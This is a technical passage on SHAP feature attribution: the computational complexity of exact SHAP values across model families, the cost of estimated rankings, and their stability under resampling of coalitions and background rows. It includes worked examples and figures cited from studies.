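For logistic regression, the difficulty of computing exact SHAP values depends on whether they explain the log-odds or the probability. The log-odds are linear in the features, so the formula for linear models gives exact attributions. The probability is a curved function of the log-odds, and Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing its average is #P-hard, even when every feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

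The proof relies on the difficulty of counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals. For example, a model's coefficients can be proportional to 1, 2 and 3, and large enough that the logistic curve is almost a step. If the step is just below a total of 3, the average output is about 5/8, because five of the eight combinations of features have a total of at least 3. If the step is just above 3, the average is about 3/8. The difference of 2/8 means that two combinations, {3} and {1, 2}, total exactly 3. A fast way to compute a logistic regression's average output would therefore solve the counting problem quickly for lists of any length.

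An analyst can still list all 1,024 coalitions of ten features and rank the features on the probability scale. With 100 features, only the log-odds ranking has a simple exact formula, and it may order the features differently from the probability ranking, as the earlier example with two background rows showed.

### Model families, SHAP versions and data

Marzouk and colleagues extended these results to all three versions of SHAP and three kinds of data distribution. The simplest treats the features as independent. The second gives equal weight to each row of a finite dataset. The third, a hidden Markov model, includes the other two as special cases. In this model, an unobserved state changes from one feature to the next and influences each feature's value.

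The table combines rows with the same results. A dash means that Marzouk and colleagues list no result, and "hard" means that a polynomial-time method would contradict a standard conjecture. (coNP-hard problems are the counterparts of NP-hard ones, asking whether no solution exists.)

| Model | SHAP version | Independent features | Finite dataset | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, single tree, sum of trees, weighted automaton | Baseline, interventional | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
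| | Conditional | Polynomial | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Trees that vote on a class | Baseline | – | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| | Interventional, conditional | #P-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid units | Baseline | – | Hard | Hard |
| | Interventional | NP-hard | Hard | NP-hard |
| | Conditional | NP-hard | – | NP-hard |
| Recurrent neural network with ReLU units | Baseline | – | coNP-hard | coNP-hard |
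| | Interventional | NP-hard | coNP-hard | NP-hard |
| | Conditional | NP-hard | – | NP-hard |

A weighted automaton reads the features in sequence and multiplies together one matrix for each value. Few people use such models directly, but Marzouk and colleagues show how to convert trees and linear models into them, so one algorithm can compute exact SHAP values for all of these models.

For trees, whether a fast exact method exists depends on the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that conditional SHAP can be hard to compute even for a model that returns the value of one feature. Interventional SHAP gives that feature all the credit, but conditional SHAP also credits correlated features, as in the postcode example. They prove that computing these amounts over a finite dataset is #P-hard, a stronger result than the NP-hardness in the table.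 The model's expected output takes only a single pass through the rows, so computing SHAP values and averaging the model's output are no longer equally hard once the features are dependent.

This also means that nobody can fix TreeSHAP to compute exact conditional values from a dataset in polynomial time, unless the standard conjectures are wrong. A researcher who wants a conditional reference for a large tree model must accept an estimate, assume independence or use few features.

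#### Trees that sum scores and trees that vote

Marzouk and colleagues also found a sharp difference between tree ensembles that add their trees' outputs and those that take a majority vote. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of yes-or-no values meets every condition on a list. They build one tree per condition, which votes yes if its condition holds and an extra feature is switched on. For m conditions, they add m − 1 trees that always vote no, so a yes majority requires every condition to hold.

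The actual input is all ones and the reference input is all zeros, so each coalition of the original features corresponds to one possible assignment. The extra feature gets a positive attribution exactly when some assignment meets every condition, so any program that could compute this attribution quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly. If the model returned the number of yes votes instead of the majority, its output would be a sum of trees, and TreeSHAP could compute its SHAP values exactly.

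Boosted classifiers such as XGBoost usually add up their trees' outputs to get the log-odds of a class. TreeSHAP is therefore exact for the log-odds, but its efficient method doesn't extend to the class label. Exact SHAP values for the probability are also hard to compute. They are already hard for logistic regression, which is a special case of a boosted classifier because trees with one split each on yes-or-no features add up to a linear score. Passing each log-odds attribution through the logistic curve doesn't give the right values, because the same change in log-odds has a different effect on the probability at different starting points. TreeSHAP is exact for the probability from a random forest that averages its trees' class probabilities, because that probability is itself a sum of trees.

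### Logical circuits and tensor networks

A logical circuit computes a yes-or-no output with AND, OR and NOT gates. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for exact SHAP values on circuits where the inputs to each AND gate share no features and no two inputs to an OR gate can be true at the same time. If the features are independent, the probability that an AND gate is true is then the product of its inputs' probabilities, and for an OR gate it is their sum.

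The algorithm works upwards from the features. For each gate, it stores the total expected output over all coalitions of each size, then combines these totals at the next gate. TreeSHAP groups coalitions by size in the same way. For a circuit with C connections and d features, computing one attribution takes time proportional to Cd², not counting the extra time for arithmetic on very large numbers.

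One example is a rule that accepts a conference paper if it follows the guidelines and has either a deep theoretical result or both a new framework and nice applications. Each feature is equally likely to be present or absent. For a paper that has everything except the theoretical result, the attributions are 23/64 for following the guidelines, 15/64 each for the framework and the applications, and −9/64 for lacking the result. The ranking is exact even though the output is a label. Single decision trees for yes-or-no decisions convert easily into such circuits, so exact values can be computed for their labels too. If either restriction on the circuits is dropped, the problem becomes #P-hard.

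Tensor networks cover a broader range of models. They represent a table with one output for every possible input as many small tables that a program multiplies together. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) proves that interventional SHAP is #P-hard for tensor networks in general but takes polynomial time for tensor trains, in which the small tables form a single chain. The program can also multiply different parts of the chain in parallel, so with enough processors the time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Trees, sums of trees and linear models convert to tensor trains, so the same speed-up is possible for them in principle.

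*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists further exact methods for product-kernel models, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks. Each depends on a particular structure in the model, and none works for a model that the analyst can run but not inspect.

### Neural networks

Each sigmoid unit in a neural network is a logistic regression, so exact SHAP values are at least as hard to compute for networks of such units as for logistic regression. Switching to baseline SHAP doesn't remove this difficulty in general, which Marzouk and colleagues prove using weighted voting. If three council members have 4, 4 and 1 votes and a motion needs 8, the third member never affects the result. Deciding whether a given member ever matters is hard for large councils, and a network can approximate the vote closely enough that the member's attribution shows whether they do.

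The work on tensor networks also covers binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. Computing exact SHAP values for these networks is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, but takes polynomial time if the width is limited. The computation needed to convert such a network to a tensor train contains the factor R^W, where W is the width and R is an upper limit on how many matching inputs a unit needs to switch on. With R = 3, this factor is 243 for a width of 5 but about 7 × 10^23 for a width of 50, so the result is useful mainly for very narrow networks.

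DeepSHAP, which adapts DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values for deep networks, is much faster. It is not always exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed baseline, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as exact for them. A ReLU unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. One counterexample is the single unit f = max(0, 6a − 4b + 19c − 20), with an actual input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros. Its output is 5 when only a and c are present, 1 when all three are, and 0 for every other coalition.

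| | a | b | c | Absolute order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact SHAP | 7/6 | −4/3 | 7/6 | b, then a and c tied |
| DeepLIFT's rescale rule | 2/7 | −4/21 | 19/21 | c, a, b |

DeepSHAP relies on the rescale rule, which divides the change in a unit's output among the features in proportion to each one's share of the change in the unit's total input. The attributions add up to 1 in both rows, but the feature that exact SHAP ranks first comes last under DeepSHAP. A researcher who used DeepSHAP as an exact reference here would penalise an explainer that ranked the features correctly.

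### Are global values easier?

Marzouk and colleagues find that averaging SHAP values over a whole distribution is often no harder than explaining one prediction. For trees, sums of trees and linear models, the global baseline and interventional values also take polynomial time. They prove that global baseline SHAP is at least as hard to compute as local baseline SHAP when the distribution can be any finite dataset, since a dataset may consist of a single row.

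These results concern the average of the signed SHAP values, where positive and negative values can cancel out. In a linear model, for example, every feature's interventional attribution averages exactly zero over the background data, so all the features tie. The mean absolute value is more useful. For a finite list of rows, a program can compute it by explaining every row and averaging the absolute values, which takes polynomial time whenever explaining a single row does.

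### Is the order easier to find than the values?

A ranking contains less information than the attributions, so it could be easier to compute. Arenas and colleagues use a formula for the difference between two attributions that makes the question precise:

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\bigr]$$

The difference between two features' attributions depends only on coalitions that contain exactly one of them. In the three-feature example f = 2a − 3b + 4ac, replacing c with a raises the output by 2 whether or not b is present, so a's attribution is 2 higher than c's.

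For some models, features can be ranked by SHAP value without computing the values. One example is the probability from a logistic regression, explained against a single reference input. If changing feature i from its reference value to its actual value adds more to the log-odds than doing the same for feature j, then replacing j with i raises the probability in every coalition, so i has the higher SHAP value. The signed ranking is therefore the same for the probability as for the log-odds, even when there are too many features to compute the SHAP values for the probability exactly.

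The absolute order is harder because it also requires comparing features that raise the output with features that lower it. For example, in the ReLU unit above, feature a adds 6 to the total input and b subtracts only 4, but b has the larger absolute attribution.

In general, however, finding the order isn't easy. Arenas and colleagues consider models that return 1 if all the features on at least one of several short lists are 1. For example, a loan rule might approve anyone who has a salary and savings, or savings and a guarantor. They prove that deciding which of two features has the higher signed score is hard, even if no list has more than three features and each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. A polynomial-time method, even one that may give the wrong answer up to a quarter of the time, would imply that NP = RP. Fast randomised algorithms could then solve a huge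 range of search problems, which few computer scientists believe is possible.

The theorem is about signed scores, but ranking features by absolute score is hard too. The hard cases in the proof compare two features whose actual value is 0. In these models, a value of 0 can only lower the output, so both scores are zero or negative and the absolute order is the reverse of the signed order.

Approximating the scores can be just as hard. For lists of at most two features, Arenas and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time randomised method can reliably get within any fixed percentage of the correct score, unless NP = RP. This holds even though fast methods exist for approximating the fraction of inputs that such a model accepts. But percentage error is a strict standard, because when the correct score is zero, the estimate must be exactly zero. The scores in their proof are also extremely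 small.

The result doesn't rule out estimates within a fixed distance of the correct score, such as 0.01. These are enough to order features whose scores are far apart, but not features whose scores are nearly tied. The order of near-ties may not matter much to someone who only wants the main reasons for a prediction.

Guaranteed bounds could also confirm part of a ranking without exact values. *Verified SHAP* (2026) develops provable bounds on the exact Shapley values of neural networks. If the bounds put one feature's absolute attribution between 3.9 and 4.2 and another's between 2.8 and 3.3, the first is certain to rank higher. If the ranges overlap, the two features should stay unranked in the reference until tighter bounds separate them.

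## What does an estimated SHAP ranking cost for one prediction?

An estimated ranking can take anything from a fraction of a second to several minutes per prediction, depending mostly on how often the model has to run. An estimator that works for any model can only feed it altered inputs and record the outputs. The total time is therefore roughly

$$\text{time} = \text{predictions} \times \text{coalitions} \times \text{background rows} \times \text{time per model input}$$

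Each coalition requires one model input per background row. More features usually require more coalitions, and therefore more inputs. The time per input is an average because graphics processors (GPUs) run many inputs at once.

### KernelSHAP as a regression

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, set out KernelSHAP's regression in three steps:

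1. Draw a sample of coalitions, leaving out the empty and full ones.
2. Run the model to get v(S) for each of them, and for the empty and full coalitions.
3. Find the attributions that best predict these outputs, while adding up exactly to v(N) − v(∅).

If the sample contains every coalition, the last step minimises

$$\sum_{S} w(|S|)\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i - \bigl[v(S)-v(\emptyset)\bigr]\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(s) = \frac{1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

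and the result is exactly the Shapley values. Otherwise, KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to these weights, which favour very small and very large coalitions, and each one drawn then counts equally in the fit.

In the example f = 2a − 3b + 4ac, all six intermediate coalitions have the same weight. The coalition {a} has an output of 2, which suggests an attribution of 2 for a. The coalition {b, c} has an output of −3, which suggests 6 for a, since the attributions must add up to 3. The best compromise is 4. Similarly, {b} and {a, c} both suggest −3 for b, while {c} and {a, b} suggest 0 and 4 for c, so c gets 2.

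If KernelSHAP had drawn only {a} and {b}, it would have attributed 2 to a, −3 to b and the remaining 4 to c. The ranking would have been c, b, a, the reverse of the correct one. Adding the opposite coalitions, {b, c} and {a, c}, restores the exact values. The SHAP library uses this technique, called paired sampling, but it doesn't make the results exact for every model.

According to SHAP's documentation, KernelSHAP evaluates 2d + 2,048 coalitions by default for d features. For 21 features, that is 2,090 coalitions, about 0.1% of all possible ones. Since version 0.47.0, KernelSHAP also selects only ten features for the regression by default. At least 11 of the 21 features would then tie at zero, so anyone who needs the full ranking has to change this setting.

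### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling adds features one at a time, as in the definition of the Shapley value, but averages over only a few random orders. It goes through each order forwards and then in reverse.

In the example, the order a, b, c gives changes of 2, −3 and 4, and the reverse order gives 6, −3 and 0. Averaging the two changes for each feature gives the exact SHAP values, 4, −3 and 2. According to SHAP's documentation, one forward and one reverse pass give exact values for any model whose interactions involve at most two features. This is because each feature in an interacting pair comes second exactly once.

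Larger interactions need more orders. For a term 6abc, the same two passes would give 3 to a, 0 to b and 3 to c, but each should get 2. The attributions still add up to 6, as KernelSHAP's would, so a correct sum is no evidence that either method has estimated the individual attributions well.

### A day of computing for ten features

The 2026 study by Hwang and colleagues shows how quickly the cost adds up. In one experiment, the researchers explained 9,000 predictions from a credit dataset with ten features, using 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows:

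$$9{,}000 \times 1{,}024 \times 100 = 921.6 \text{ million model inputs}$$

The run took about 24 hours on one NVIDIA L40S GPU, or 9.6 seconds per prediction. Each prediction required 102,400 model inputs, which took less than a ten-thousandth of a second each. The researchers did one run for each of five backgrounds, so a full set of runs for one model took about five days.

Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, so this run covered all of them, and better sampling of coalitions couldn't have improved it. Only the background was sampled. Using 1,000 background rows instead of 100 would have taken about ten days per run.

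Some of this computation was avoidable. Hwang and colleagues used general-purpose estimators even for tree models so that they could treat all their models alike. For a single tree or a random forest, interventional TreeSHAP could have calculated the same values from the same background data without listing coalitions.

### Counting calls to a language model

For a language model, each model input is a separate prompt. When AlMarri and colleagues checked language models' accounts of themselves against SHAP, they used permutation sampling to reduce the number of prompts. For the loan task, which has 21 features, they used four permutations and five background rows. They calculated that this required 4 × (21 + 1) × 5 = 440 calls per prediction, and estimated that KernelSHAP would need 5 × 21² = 2,205, about five times as many.

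Both figures look too low when checked against the SHAP library's documentation. The researchers got four permutations from a limit of 200 evaluations by allowing 2 × 21 = 42 per permutation, to cover both directions. But when they counted calls, they allowed only 22 per permutation, enough for one direction. The documentation gives 2 × (21 + 1) = 44, so the total is 880. It can be lower because the program skips an evaluation when a feature has the same value in the input and the background. The KernelSHAP estimate uses 21² = 441 coalitions, but the default is 2,090.

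| Method and source of the count | Coalitions | Calls per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling, AlMarri and colleagues | 88 | 440 |
| Permutation sampling, SHAP documentation | 176 | 880 |
| KernelSHAP, AlMarri and colleagues | 441 | 2,205 |
| KernelSHAP, SHAP documentation (default) | 2,090 | 10,450 |

By the documentation's figures, four permutations need about one-twelfth as many calls as KernelSHAP's default. But an analyst can also set KernelSHAP to use 176 coalitions, and it would then need the same 880 calls. The difference comes from evaluating fewer coalitions, so it doesn't show which method ranks features better for the same number of calls.

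At 880 calls per prediction, the study's 250 loan predictions would require about 220,000 calls to each language model. At ten calls per second, that would take about six hours, compared with three days for KernelSHAP's default setting.

### Why some models are slow even with few features

A model can have few features and still take a long time to run. A nearest-neighbour model stores its training data and compares each new input with the stored rows. If it stored the credit dataset's 36,000 training rows and checked every row for each input, explaining one prediction with 102,400 inputs would take about 3.7 billion comparisons. A search index can reduce this number, but the running time still depends on the amount of stored data as well as the number of features.

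Kernel machines, such as support vector machines with curved boundaries, have a similar problem. They compare each input with the training rows that define the boundary, which may number in the thousands. Exact methods exist for some kernel machines, but studies don't always use them. For example, *XAI and Android Malware Models* (2024) used KernelSHAP for both a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour model.

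A large neural network performs millions or billions of multiplications per input, even when the input has few features. A language model also has to process a prompt and generate an answer. With ten features and 100 background rows, evaluating every coalition would take 102,400 prompts, or almost three hours per prediction at ten prompts per second.

#### Measured times in 2026

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) report average SHAP running times for five families of models. They explained 50 predictions for each tabular dataset and 20 for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. "Exact" means the program evaluated every coalition, and "sampling" means it used random feature orders to estimate each feature's attribution separately.

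| Model family | SHAP estimator | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Exact | Adult 3.4, Corral 0.1 |
| Decision tree | Exact | Iris 0.0, Mux6 0.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | Permutation | Connect-4 21.7, Spambase 0.5, SPECTF 0.7 |
| Boosted trees | Sampling | Clean1 6.8, Coil 28.2, DNA 23.0 |
| Convolutional network for images | Sampling | MNIST 281.3 |

The datasets and estimators differ as well as the model families, so these times don't show how fast SHAP can be for each family. The decision trees were fast partly because their datasets have only four and six features, so there are at most 64 coalitions. The logistic regressions and boosted trees would probably have been much faster with their exact shortcuts, at least for the log-odds.

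Storing more data made nearest-neighbour models slower to explain. Connect-4 has fewer features than Spambase (42 compared with 57) but about 15 times as many rows, and each explanation took about 43 times as long.

Each explanation for the image network took almost five minutes, and even then the estimates may not be very precise. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. By default, SHAP's sampling estimator evaluates the model 2d + 2,048 times, where d is the number of features. With each pixel as a feature, that is 3,616 evaluations, or fewer than five per pixel.

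### Ways to cut the cost

Skipping evaluations for features that already match the background saves time without changing the ranking, and so does using faster hardware. RAPIDS, a collection of GPU software, includes versions of KernelSHAP and permutation sampling that speed up SHAP's own calculations, but according to its documentation, data transfers and the speed of the model can limit the gains. Methods that save more time usually change the reference ranking or add error to it.

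#### Choosing coalitions better

Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP changes how often KernelSHAP draws coalitions of each size. A leverage score measures how much a regression depends on a single data point, here a coalition. Calculating every score directly would mean listing all the coalitions, but Musco and Witter prove that a coalition's score depends only on its size. The program can therefore pick a size, with every size equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size.

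With 20 features, KernelSHAP's weights assign 30% of the draws to coalitions of one or 19 features and only 3% to coalitions of ten. Leverage SHAP assigns 11% and 5% to the same two groups. For a fixed level of accuracy, the number of coalitions Leverage SHAP needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Musco and Witter had no comparable guarantee for KernelSHAP when they first submitted their paper, but later work has provided one.

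In experiments, Leverage SHAP's error was about 50% lower on average than that of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP, which already uses paired sampling and avoids some repeated draws. Halving the error would normally take at least twice as many coalitions, so Leverage SHAP substantially reduces the sampling needed for very little extra work. The advantage was greatest with many features and few samples. But the guarantee covers the overall fit and average error, so two features with similar attributions can still be ranked in the wrong order.

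#### Using fewer background rows

Cutting the background from 100 rows to five reduces the computation by a factor of 20. For larger problems, the KernelSHAP documentation recommends a single reference value or a K-Means summary, and AlMarri and colleagues used five K-Means centres. However, a K-Means summary can produce a noticeably different ranking from the full dataset, as it did with the credit data.

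A ranking computed from a small random sample of rows estimates the full-data ranking, with some sampling error. Hwang and colleagues also tested Compress Then Explain, which selects rows that together resemble the full dataset. This selection didn't help for the decision tree on the credit data, where the top three features differed from the full-data result by more than the researchers' threshold in 16% of comparisons, against 6% with random rows.

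#### Grouping or dropping features

Treating related columns as one feature can save a lot of computation. If a dataset has nine ordinary features and one categorical feature encoded as six yes-or-no columns, the model receives 15 columns, which form 32,768 coalitions. Treating the six columns as one feature reduces this to 1,024. For an MNIST image, grouping the 784 pixels into 49 square regions reduces one forward and reverse pass from 1,570 evaluations to 100.

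The drawback of grouping features is that the ranking doesn't order the features within a group. A group's attribution can also differ from the sum of its members' attributions. In the term 6abc, each feature gets 2, but if a and b form a group, the group gets 3 and c gets 3.

SHAP's *Permutation explainer* can also calculate Owen values, which take the groups into account but still give each feature its own attribution. For this term, a and b would get 1.5 each and c would get 3, so c would rank first instead of tying with a and b. An explainer meant to estimate ordinary Shapley values would score lower against that reference even if its estimates were exact.

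Other studies drop features before they train the model. AlMarri and colleagues kept 20 of the 64 features in their bankruptcy data, choosing them by their importance to a boosted-tree model. *XAI and Android Malware Models* used random forests to choose features because SHAP takes a lot of computation. Dropping features first is reasonable if people will use the smaller model. But choosing them this way may favour features that work well in tree models, and a ranking for the smaller model doesn't explain a model trained on all the features.

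#### Training a network to explain

KernelSHAP has to solve a new regression for every prediction. Alkhatib and colleagues explain that FastSHAP avoids this by training a network that gives all the attributions for a new input in a single pass.

Whether training saves time depends on how many predictions need explaining. Suppose training makes 100 passes through 36,000 rows, using 32 coalitions per row in each pass and one randomly drawn background row per coalition. The model being explained would have to process 115.2 million inputs, as many as for explaining 1,125 predictions at 102,400 inputs each. Training would be wasteful for 100 predictions but would save most of the computation for 9,000.

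The resulting ranking contains the network's errors, and measuring those errors requires explaining a few predictions with a slower method. ViaSHAP needs no separate explainer, but it has to replace the original model, so it can't provide a reference ranking for a model already in use.

#### Explaining fewer predictions

Explaining only a random sample of predictions is often the easiest way to reduce computing time. If the rank correlations between two explainers have a standard deviation of 0.3 across predictions, the average over 100 random predictions has a standard error of 0.03. At 9.6 seconds each, explaining 100 predictions from the credit study would take 16 minutes, instead of 24 hours for the full set.

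Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose choosing predictions by how uncertain the model is about them. Their measure is the disagreement between the trees of a random forest, for example, or between repeated runs of a neural network with some of its units randomly switched off. If measuring the uncertainty takes u model evaluations, an explanation takes e, and the analyst skips a share s of the predictions, the cost relative to explaining everything is

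$$q = \frac{u}{e} + 1 - s$$

With 50 evaluations for uncertainty, 5,000 for a LIME explanation and half the predictions skipped, the cost is 51% of the original.

The researchers also measured how much each ranking changed when they added noise to the input. For random forests explained by TreeSHAP, skipping the most uncertain half raised the average Kendall's correlation between the original and noisy rankings from 0.74 to 0.78 for wine data, from 0.82 to 0.94 for beans and from 0.88 to 0.97 for rice. For a neural network explained by LIME, the correlation rose for beans and rice but fell slightly for wine.

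That selection can help a company avoid showing people fragile explanations, although uncertain predictions may be the ones people most want explained. It is a poor way to choose predictions for comparing explainers, because the remaining predictions have more stable rankings and two explainers may agree on them more than on a typical prediction. Mikriukov and colleagues also suggest using an explainer that needs little computation for confident predictions and one that needs more for the rest, but a reference built this way would use a different method for the harder cases.

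### When only some models get SHAP rankings

Long running times can also lead researchers to leave out whole models or datasets. In *ShapG*, Zhao, Liu and Parilina (2025) compared their own global ranking method with KernelSHAP on house-price data with 13 features. KernelSHAP took 215 seconds for a boosted-tree model and 902 seconds for a neural network. For a vaccination survey with 35 features, they left KernelSHAP out because they estimated that it would take about three days for the boosted-tree model and 27 days for the neural network.

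The extra features probably weren't the main reason for the jump, because KernelSHAP's default number of coalitions rises only from 2,074 with 13 features to 2,118 with 35. The survey has about 26,700 rows, compared with 506 for the house prices. If the number of predictions explained and the size of the background both grew in proportion to the dataset, the work would have increased by a factor of almost 2,800. Explaining fewer people against a smaller background might have made the comparison possible.

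Zhao and colleagues also ranked features for several combined models, such as a neural network paired with nearest neighbours, but only with their own method. They report that the SHAP methods often failed to run on complex models. The results for the combined models show that their method runs, but not how closely it agrees with SHAP.

Other papers also used SHAP on only some of their data. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* left a superconductivity dataset out of its SHAP comparison, partly for computational reasons, so its high average correlations don't cover that dataset. Mikriukov and colleagues used SHAP for tabular data but explained their image network only with gradient-based methods.

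These omissions can bias a comparison because the cheapest models are often the ones on which explainers agree most. On a linear model, as noted earlier, some explainers match SHAP exactly. Suppose two explainers, P and Q, have these average rank correlations with SHAP:

| Model family | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Boosted trees | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.55 | 0.70 |
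| Large neural network | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Average of the first two | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| Average of all four | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Researchers with only enough compute to run SHAP on linear regression and boosted trees would conclude that P agrees with SHAP more closely than Q does, but the full comparison favours Q. Both averages are also higher without the models that need more compute.

Even a comparison that includes every model family can mislead if the quality of the SHAP reference varies between them. *XAI and Android Malware Models* used TreeSHAP for its random forest, KernelSHAP for two other models and DeepSHAP for its neural network. If another explainer agreed less with SHAP on the neural network than on the forest, the cause could be the network itself or DeepSHAP's approximation. Using fewer coalitions for slow models creates a similar ambiguity, because error in the reference tends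 to lower the measured agreement.

The output that SHAP explains can also differ between model families. In *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (2026), SHAP explained the log-odds for logistic regression and XGBoost but the probability for the other five models. The study therefore converted each model's attributions to shares of their total before comparing them. This puts them on a common scale, but it can't undo changes in feature order caused by explaining a different output.

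Software can also distort speed comparisons. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) used KernelSHAP for decision trees because TreeSHAP didn't support trees built in Orange3, the software it used. KernelSHAP was slower on those trees than both methods it was compared with, even though trees are among the models on which SHAP can run fastest.

Researchers can often avoid these gaps by explaining fewer predictions from every family instead of dropping the slow families. At 281.3 seconds each, 100 explanations of the image network would take just under eight hours. Researchers could then explain 100 random predictions per family, with the same output and the same rule for choosing the background, and report each family's result separately. If they still have to leave out a family, their conclusion should cover only the families tested.

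## When is an estimated SHAP ranking stable enough to compare against?

An estimated SHAP ranking is stable enough to compare against if another estimate would put the features in the same order. Features with similar SHAP values swap places more easily than features whose values are far apart, so part of a ranking is often reliable when the rest isn't.

A SHAP ranking can change between runs because the estimator drew different coalitions or background rows, or because someone retrained the model. Different draws give different estimates of the same attributions, and more sampling reduces this error. Retraining changes the attributions themselves, so the ranking can change even if SHAP is computed exactly.

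Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study how retraining affects global rankings. If income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, a credit model can rely on either, and a new random seed can change which one ranks first. They find such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also prove that no ranking can agree with every such model, stay the same after retraining and put all the features in order. If two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, an unchanging ranking must contradict one of the models or leave the pair tied.

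The proposed remedy is to average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and report ties. This suits someone studying the data, but the average is the wrong reference for checking an explanation of one particular model. An explainer that described that model perfectly could score lower because its ranking differed from the average.

### Five runs of the same explanation

Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of variation by rerunning SHAP on a fixed model and, separately, retraining the model with SHAP's settings fixed. They tested a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, a small conventional neural network and an FT-Transformer, a neural network that applies the attention mechanism of language models to table columns. For each prediction, they ran SHAP five times, usually with 100 background rows, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

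They used three scores: the distance between the two sets of attributions, the overlap between the top three features, and rank-biased overlap. To judge whether a difference was large, they generated random explanations. For the distance, they divided a total attribution of 0.4 among the features at random, giving most of it to about a third of them. For the rankings, they randomly shuffled a common order, making orders with more reversed pairs less likely. A difference counted as large if it exceeded the lowest average difference that any version of these random models produced.

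By this standard, almost no distances were large, but many changes in the top three were. The two thresholds aren't equally strict, which makes this contrast less striking. By the paper's formula, the distance threshold for ten features is about 0.125. On the larger credit dataset, attributions from 100 random rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those for the full background. Replacing a single feature in the top three, however, was enough to exceed the threshold. The researchers had also chosen the amount of shuffling to match the variation they observed, so the threshold isn't a test against chance, and they don't present it as one.

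The raw frequencies are easier to interpret. These are for the FT-Transformer, explained by KernelSHAP with 100 random background rows:

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Run pairs with different top features | Run pairs with different top-three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 5.9% | 30% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Census income | 45,960 | 8 | – | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 42.9% | 49% |

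For 67.7% of applicants in Give Me Some Credit, the larger credit dataset, the five runs did not all rank the same feature first. The feature with the largest average attribution over the five runs ranked first in 70.2% of individual runs on this dataset, compared with about 96–97% on Diabetes and German Credit. The top feature also varied between runs for some confident predictions.

#### Which kind of sampling caused the variation?

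On Give Me Some Credit, KernelSHAP used all 1,024 coalitions, so the variation between runs must have come almost entirely from the background rows. Each run compared the applicant with a different 100 people. When the number of rows was raised to 1,600, the share of run pairs with different top-three sets fell from 49% to 19%.

The two smaller datasets support this reading. On Diabetes, KernelSHAP also covered every coalition, and no large differences remained when every run used all 313 training rows as the background. German Credit has 65,536 coalitions, of which KernelSHAP used at most 1,024. With all 790 training rows as the background, the top three features still differed in about 9–13% of run pairs for the neural networks. Every run used the same rows, so these differences probably came from sampling the coalitions.

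Hwang and colleagues don't attribute all the variation between runs to the background, because the seed they set for each run didn't control all the randomness in KernelSHAP's coalition sampling, and they couldn't confirm that it did for permutation sampling. This caveat matters for German Credit with 100 rows, where both kinds of sampling varied, but much less for KernelSHAP on Give Me Some Credit, where it had no coalitions to sample.

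Retraining the model generally changed the rankings more than rerunning SHAP did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. This fits the idea that retrained models differ more from one another when the training set is small.

When a dataset has hundreds of features, KernelSHAP's default of keeping only ten can make its rankings even less stable. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, the lists of ten from two runs typically shared only about five features. The top feature differed in 34% to 38% of run pairs.

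*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) isolated the effect of the background by using DeepSHAP, which doesn't sample coalitions. The study explained a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care, redrawing the background 100 times at each of several sizes. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,000 rows reduced the variance of the attributions by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the feature. The middle of the global ranking changed the most. This is partly expected, since features there can move up or down, while the top feature can only move down.

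### Why clustering gives repeatable but different rankings

The decision tree described earlier, whose K-Means rankings were repeatable but rarely matched the full-background ones, wasn't an exception. Across all the models that Hwang and colleagues trained on Give Me Some Credit, the top three differed in 78% to 90% of comparisons. (For the neural networks, some of the difference may have another cause, because the two sets of runs didn't always reproduce the same model output. The tree models didn't have this problem.)

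K-Means is repeatable because it tends to find similar cluster centres whenever it runs on the same data. The rankings differ because a model's output for an average row is generally not the average of its outputs for individual rows. For example, suppose the model is f = a² + 5b, the input is a = 3, b = 1, and the background has three rows, with a equal to −3, 0 and 3, and b always 0. The average of a² is 6, so the attribution of a is 9 − 6 = 3, and that of b is 5. A single cluster centre has a = 0, which raises the attribution of a to 9 and leaves that of b at 5, so a now ranks first.

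| Background | Attribution of a | Attribution of b | SHAP ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
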